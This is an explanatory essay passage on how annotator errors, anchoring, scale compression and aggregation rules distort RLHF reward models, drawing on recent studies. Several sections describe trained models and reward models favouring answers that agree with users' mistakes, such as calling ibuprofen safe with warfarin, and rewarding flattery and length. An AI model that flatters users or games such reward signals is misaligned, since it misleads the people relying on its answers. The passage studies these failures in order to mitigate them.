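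Suppose an annotator judges a share *c* of items carefully, always repeats a careful judgment, and otherwise picks one of two answers at random. They will agree with themselves (1 + *c*²)/2 of the time, which is 82% if *c* is 0.8 and 68% if it is 0.6. The $250 of repeats in Ghafouri and colleagues' example pays for 500 judgments, or 25 for each of 20 annotators. With so few, chance alone would typically move a person's self-agreement rate by about 8 percentage points. The repeats would therefore give a good estimate of the noise in the whole dataset but only a rough one for each annotator.

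**Different wordings and starting points.** Repeats can't detect an error that happens every time, such as the pull of a starting number. Varying the number at random can. If the pull is proportional to the distance between the starting number and the true utility, then:

reply = (1 − *k*) × *u* + *k* × starting number

The 0.19 gap that Augestad and colleagues found between replies from the highest and lowest starting points corresponds to a *k* of 0.19. If everyone's search starts at 0.5, a true utility of 0.9 produces an average reply of about 0.82, and the developer cannot detect the error. If the starting points vary, the developer can estimate *k* from the replies and work back to 0.9. This correction needs no extra judgments, but it assumes the pull is proportional.

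The effect of wording is harder to correct because no wording is neutral. A developer can measure how much the wording matters by telling half the annotators that a model is right 90% of the time and the rest that it is wrong 10% of the time. But the average of the two groups' answers isn't necessarily closer to what people want than either group's answers.

**Reference examples.** Whitfill and Slocum sometimes asked annotators to value an improvement relative to a reference improvement. A second reference would help further. If all annotators value the same small improvement and the same large one, a developer can set those amounts to 0 and 1 and place each person's other amounts between them. Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, this removes the extra dollar in the earlier example. But it assumes the two references matter equally to everyone, so it would hide any real disagreement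 about them. There is little evidence that examples improve the answers themselves, because EuroQol added its practice states together with other changes.

**Showing people their contradictions.** EuroQol's feedback screen is the best-tested of these ideas, and an annotation website could easily include one. It might show an annotator ten chatbot mistakes, ranked by the harm they had assigned to each, and ask whether any seemed out of place. But most people in Wu's experiment accepted a false record of their own choice. Annotators may likewise approve whatever ranking they see, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

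A screen that showed two wordings of the same question side by side could also reduce framing effects. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, everyone chose the better pair of gambles once they saw the combined results. An annotator who noticed that they had valued "I don't know" at 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other could decide which value they meant.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied bonuses for annotators who do well on hidden questions with known answers. They conclude that the hidden questions should have nearly certain answers and look just like the ordinary ones. In experiments with online workers, these questions revealed more about how people were working than did standard attention checks such as an instruction to pick a particular option.

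Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of bonus by how much a company loses because it can check only *n* of an annotator's judgments. When *n* is large, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) if the bonus is all or nothing, and to 1/*n* if pay rises steadily with the score. By those formulas, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with the first kind of bonus and 75% with the second. These rates are theoretical and assume that the company can measure quality.

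For utilities, that assumption is only partly true. A bonus can reward annotators for knowing or looking up the right answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, which a pharmacist can supply, but nobody can supply the right answer to whether "I don't know" is worth 0.9 or 0.7. Whitfill and Slocum's bonuses for agreement with other annotators don't solve this, because if most people overvalue "I don't know", the bonus rewards everyone else for doing the same.

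## How much error can a reward model absorb?

Even with bonuses, practice questions and feedback screens, annotators' utilities will contain errors. The harm depends more on the pattern of these errors than on their size. Averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones, and further training can turn a small shared error into a large change in behaviour.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose annotators' utilities for "I don't know" have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a badly chosen starting number makes them 0.1 too low on average. Averaging *n* replies reduces the random error to 0.3/√*n* but leaves the shared error at 0.1. The last column shows the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

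| Annotators | Random error | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Going from nine annotators to 900 costs a hundred times as much and lowers the total error only from 0.14 to 0.10.

When developers train a reward model on stated amounts with squared-error loss, its best prediction is the average amount for similar pairs, so errors that cancel out don't change the predicted gap. But random mistakes in comparisons shrink the gap, as the earlier experiment with reversed labels showed. Amounts lose this advantage near the end of a scale. On a scale that ends at 1, someone whose true utility is 0.95 can't overshoot by more than 0.05, so careless replies pull the average towards the middle.

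Annotators can also share some of their errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that when annotators work under the same stressful conditions, what they reward may shift in the same way. By a standard formula, *n* replies whose errors have a correlation of ρ are only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 900 annotators are about as informative as ten independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no measurements, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

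Random errors in labels can also lead to systematic errors in a reward model's scores. When Wu reversed half of the labels, the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

Overvaluing every answer by the same amount does no harm, because training depends only on the differences in value between answers. Overvaluing only some answers, such as long or friendly ones, does harm, because a reward model can detect length and tone but not whether annotators were right to reward them.

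Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when annotators favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Developers usually train a model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(β*r*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Because annotators like agreement, every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.2 higher than every correction.

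| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The error in the reward is the same in every row. Developers who train harder therefore need more accurate rewards.

Training can favour corrections even when annotators usually prefer agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the effect of light training depends on the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that annotators choose the agreeing answer over a correction. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be plainly dangerous. The average is about −0.1, so training favours corrections.

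To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a mistake and, for each, collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. The same selection method can therefore increase or reduce the error, depending on the reward model.

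*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested were biased towards answers that agree with the user. The test covered only questions on which a model had scored the correct answer highest before the user suggested a wrong one, so failure to identify the correct answer can't explain the result. Four newer models did much better than an older one.

Methods designed for random errors may fail when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared training methods after reversing labels at random or according to answer length. When at least 20% of labels had length-related errors, one method built to tolerate noise did worse than ordinary comparison-based training. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to preferences that small changes in the model could overturn, performed better.

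### When annotators compress the scale

Scope insensitivity, described earlier, can lead a developer to choose the wrong model even when annotators rank every improvement correctly. Suppose Model A makes one improvement worth 1.0, such as correcting dangerous advice, and Model B makes six small improvements worth 0.1 each. Model A is better, by 1.0 to 0.6.

Now suppose annotators report the square root of each true value. The large repair stays at 1.0, but each small one rises to about 0.32, so B's six repairs total about 1.9 and the developer chooses B. The reports still rank the repairs correctly, but they make four small repairs worth more than the large one, when it really takes ten to equal it.

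More annotators wouldn't help if they all compressed the scale in this way. Dividing each annotator's numbers by their standard deviation wouldn't help either, because that leaves the ratio between the large and small repairs unchanged. A developer could check for compression by asking annotators how many spelling corrections would be as valuable as a particular safety correction. If they say ten, but the amounts they gave separately have a ratio of three to one, the developer knows to investigate.

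*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a theorem that shows few kinds of distortion are harmless. Two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from adjustments that cancel out over a sequence of decisions. Taking the square root of every reward can therefore change the ranking.

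### Annotators with wider scales

Suppose Ana's stated amounts run from $0 to $10 and Ben's from $0 to $1. Ana would pay $2 for the first of two answers over the second, and Ben would pay 80 cents for the second over the first. On average, the first answer is worth 60 cents more than the second, although Ben's preference is much stronger relative to his range.

Dividing each amount by the top of the person's range gives 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, and the average now favours the second answer by 0.3. This normalisation assumes that Ana's $10 improvement and Ben's $1 improvement are equally valuable. But Ana may be a nurse who has seen what bad drug advice does, and Ben may rarely think any answer matters much. Their individual choices can't show whether the two improvements are equally valuable, because the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary, so the developer has to decide how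 to compare utilities between people.

Normalisation can also magnify noise. If Ben sees no real difference between answers and enters small amounts at random, dividing by his range or standard deviation gives his guesses as wide a spread as Ana's considered views. A developer should therefore check whether a person's replies are repeatable before normalising them.

Comparisons avoid differences in stated amounts but have a similar problem with consistency. Liu and colleagues, whose work on bonuses for annotators appeared earlier, describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a commitment level, *c*, for each person:

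P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A is 2 points better than B, someone with a *c* of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and someone with a *c* of 0.5 only 73%. A developer who ignored *c* would conclude that the second person's preference was half as strong as the first's. Estimating *c* for each annotator helps, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that one number per person is too simple, because someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

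Developers who use verbal scales don't have to assume that the steps on the scale are equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the data how large a difference in reward corresponds to each phrase. The paper's reward models predicted the strength of annotators' preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. The method estimates one set of boundaries between phrases for everyone, so it doesn't account for people who use the same phrase differently.

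### What comparisons do with disagreement

When developers pool comparisons from people who want different things, the reward model has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which rule it follows. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' replies but that the reward model can't see, such as the annotator's identity.

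With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users have high incomes. Telling them about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, is a small nuisance to most users and a great benefit to the rest. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of utility and 20% gain 1. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.12, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving them out. That percentage would be the same if the students who need the grants gained 100 units instead of 1.

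The rule can also overturn a majority. The table shows invented utilities for three answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of annotators | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Utility to 40% of annotators | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average utility | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest average utility, and most annotators prefer it to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had left C out, A would have won. Annotators can also exploit this. If the 60% who like A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's share would fall to 40% and A would come first.

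Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Fitting a model to stated utilities by minimizing squared error does recover that order, given enough data. This is one of the strongest arguments for collecting utilities, but it depends on people using the same scale and reporting honestly. Averaging also gives great influence to the people who state the most extreme numbers, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

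The disagreement matters less when it resembles random noise. If the answers' utilities vary around their averages in the same way and independently of each other, comparisons usually rank the answers by average utility. The Pell Grant information doesn't meet this condition because its utility depends on the user's income.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. In their dataset, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the models weren't told which. In one version, features of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, a drop that correctly indicated hidden context.

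They then made the reward model cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without cautious scoring, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, so information about disagreement helped only when the developers used it to lower the scores of disputed answers.

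### Telling disagreement from uncertainty

The same split of replies can come from firm disagreement between annotators or from uncertainty within each one. If half of annotators firmly want a threshold of 0.9 for the warfarin question and half want 0.3, a developer might offer both settings. If all the annotators are unsure, giving them more information about the harm would be more useful.

*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method meant to separate these cases. The model lists up to four beliefs that people might hold about a question, estimates how common each is, and predicts how people with that belief would answer.

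Their main example is a Van Gogh painting of a river at night, which reminds some viewers of a distant home and strikes others as peaceful. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 90% of the homesick viewers but only 10% of the others choose "sadness". By Bayes' rule, someone who chose "sadness" has this chance of being homesick:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

That reply then gets a weight of 0.9 in training the prediction for homesick viewers and 0.1 in training the other prediction. Labels such as an annotator's country or political party provide further evidence about who holds which belief, but the trained model takes only the question as input.

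Across five sets of questions about opinions, chatbot safety, art and photographs, the method predicted people's answers better than every alternative the researchers trained. On one set of American survey questions, its average error for each political party was 44% lower than the best alternative's. The gains on images were at most 12%.

Predicting the answers well doesn't prove that the listed beliefs are real, because different lists can predict the same answers. Li, Song and colleagues also tested the model on simulated annotators who each followed one of four known rules, and it sorted their replies by rule almost perfectly. The model did less well with real people. For one painting, it predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose "awe", but 80% did. It also assigned 37% of the population a belief that led to "sadness", which nobody had chosen. For now, the method is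 better suited to suggesting possible disagreements than to settling them, and a developer can check its suggestions by questioning people again. It also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't yet be used for open-ended chatbot replies.

### If the model of human error is wrong

Every method for learning from people assumes something about how their choices relate to what they want. Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Most of their results concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from a sequence of actions, so the results apply only indirectly to annotators who judge single answers.

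Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But in their proof they place the error at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also found that, under a further condition, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition is that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

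Simulations of short-sighted people and of people who underestimated chance fitted the hopeful result, as did a test in which ten people played a spacecraft-landing game. As Hong and colleagues made their model of the players more realistic, its estimate of the reward improved steadily. However, it only had to infer the position of the landing pad, whereas a chatbot's reward model has far more to learn and can go wrong in far more ways.

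Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, the squared distance between two sets of reward parameters. A reward of +0.01 for a safe answer and −0.01 for a dangerous one is numerically close to its reverse, yet the two give the higher reward to opposite answers. Skalse and Abate instead compared how rewards rank different ways of behaving, and their conclusion was much more pessimistic. They found that no standard model of behaviour can guarantee that a small error in the observations will cause only a small error in the reward, because very different goals can lead to nearly identical behaviour.

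The results differ sharply by type of mistake. If a developer misjudges how consistently a person chooses, this does no harm as long as the level of consistency stays the same throughout, because the error only rescales the rewards. But if a developer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

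These are worst cases over all possible rewards. In the earlier time trade-off example, ignoring a 5% yearly discount changed the utility of headaches only from 0.75 to 0.70, because the question involved just two simple lives. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. The two papers are therefore compatible. Small mistakes about people often do little harm, but a developer can't count on that without checking the reward in other ways.

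The type of mistake people make may matter less than whether the developer has identified it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people were only randomly inconsistent did much more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. If a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away, a developer who knows this can still learn from the choice, but one who doesn't will conclude that the person prefers the small reward.

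### Building bias into the reward model

Several recent projects try to correct for known biases during training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability, *D*, that a cognitive bias influenced an annotator's choice. They then weight the choice by:

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*m* − *D*)))

The developer sets *m*, the value of *D* at which the weight is one half, and *k*, which controls how sharply the weight falls as *D* rises. With *m* at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice with a *D* of 0.1 has a weight of 0.98 and one with a *D* of 0.9 has a weight of 0.02.

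Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A model trained with equal weights then answered correctly 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with the new weights and 42.4% for the original model.

The improvement came mainly from the language model that judged the choices, not from better use of the annotators' preferences. In another test, the simulated annotators chose the biased and correct answers equally often, so their choices contained no information about which answer was right. The new weights still raised accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for biases it recognised less than 55% of the time.

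The method could therefore help where a language model knows the right answer better than annotators do, as it might when they misjudge probabilities. It would help much less with utilities, because they have no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic.

Another approach makes the bias visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from named criteria, each with its own weight. The researchers fitted the weights to judgments by Gemma, an open language model following written principles that discourage flattery. The weight for flattery was still positive. A developer can see such a weight and penalise it, or require it to be zero or below. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly gives a reward model separate measures of length, refusals, toxicity and relevance.

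Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes. In the example above, that penalty is 0.2, which keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20% however strongly training optimizes for reward. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and strong optimization may produce kinds that the detector misses.

Correcting one bias can also let another grow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models represent length and flattery in similar ways, and that a model trained to exploit one also produced more of the other. Some of the reward for length is deserved, because longer answers can contain more useful information, so removing all of that reward would introduce a new error. A developer needs evidence of how much the extra length helps, and it can't come from annotators who like long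 answers.

### How precise the numbers need to be

The precision a developer needs depends on what the utilities are for.

| Use | What the numbers must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one question | Their order |
| Training a model on rewards | The relative sizes of differences |
| Choosing between models, or deciding which mistakes to fix first | Sizes on a scale shared by all questions |
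| Deciding when to answer | Where "I don't know" falls between a wrong answer and a correct one |

A reward model can absorb the most error when it is used to pick the best answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result depends only on how the model ranks the answers, so a compressed scale does no harm if it preserves their order. But the order can be hard to get right, because when annotators disagree, finding the answer with the highest average utility can require knowing how much each of them cares.

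Training on rewards depends on their sizes, because the formula raises e to the power of β*r*. Multiplying every reward by the same number is harmless if the developer divides β by that number, but errors in particular rewards do harm. Overvaluing an answer by 0.2 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 when β is 5 and by about 55 when β is 20.

The closer the choice between two models, the less error the developer can tolerate. If the choice is between one repair worth 1.0 and six worth 0.6 in total, the developer chooses wrongly when annotators understate the large repair relative to the small ones by a factor of more than about 1.7 (1.0/0.6). In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction worth 100 competes with improvements in style worth 0.4. Annotators could understate the correction's relative value by a factor of almost 250 and the developer would still choose correctly. Rough estimates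 are therefore enough to prevent the worst mistakes, but not to decide between models that are close in value.

Moderate errors in a threshold can also do little harm. Suppose the true utility of "I don't know" is 0.9, and a model's calibrated probabilities of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the developer sets the threshold for answering at *v* instead of 0.9, the average loss per question is (0.9 − *v*)²/2, on a scale where replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is worth 1.

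| Threshold used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 |
| 0 (always answer) | 0.405 |

An annotator who reports 0.7 instead of 0.9 has made a large error by the standards of health research, but using that report still avoids 95% of the loss from always answering. The remaining loss is small because the two thresholds lead to different decisions only when the model's probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, and most of its probabilities are outside that range.

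If the model's probabilities instead all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 does no better than always answering, and both lose an average of 0.05 per question. Before paying for more precise utilities, a developer can count how many of the model's probabilities fall between the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.
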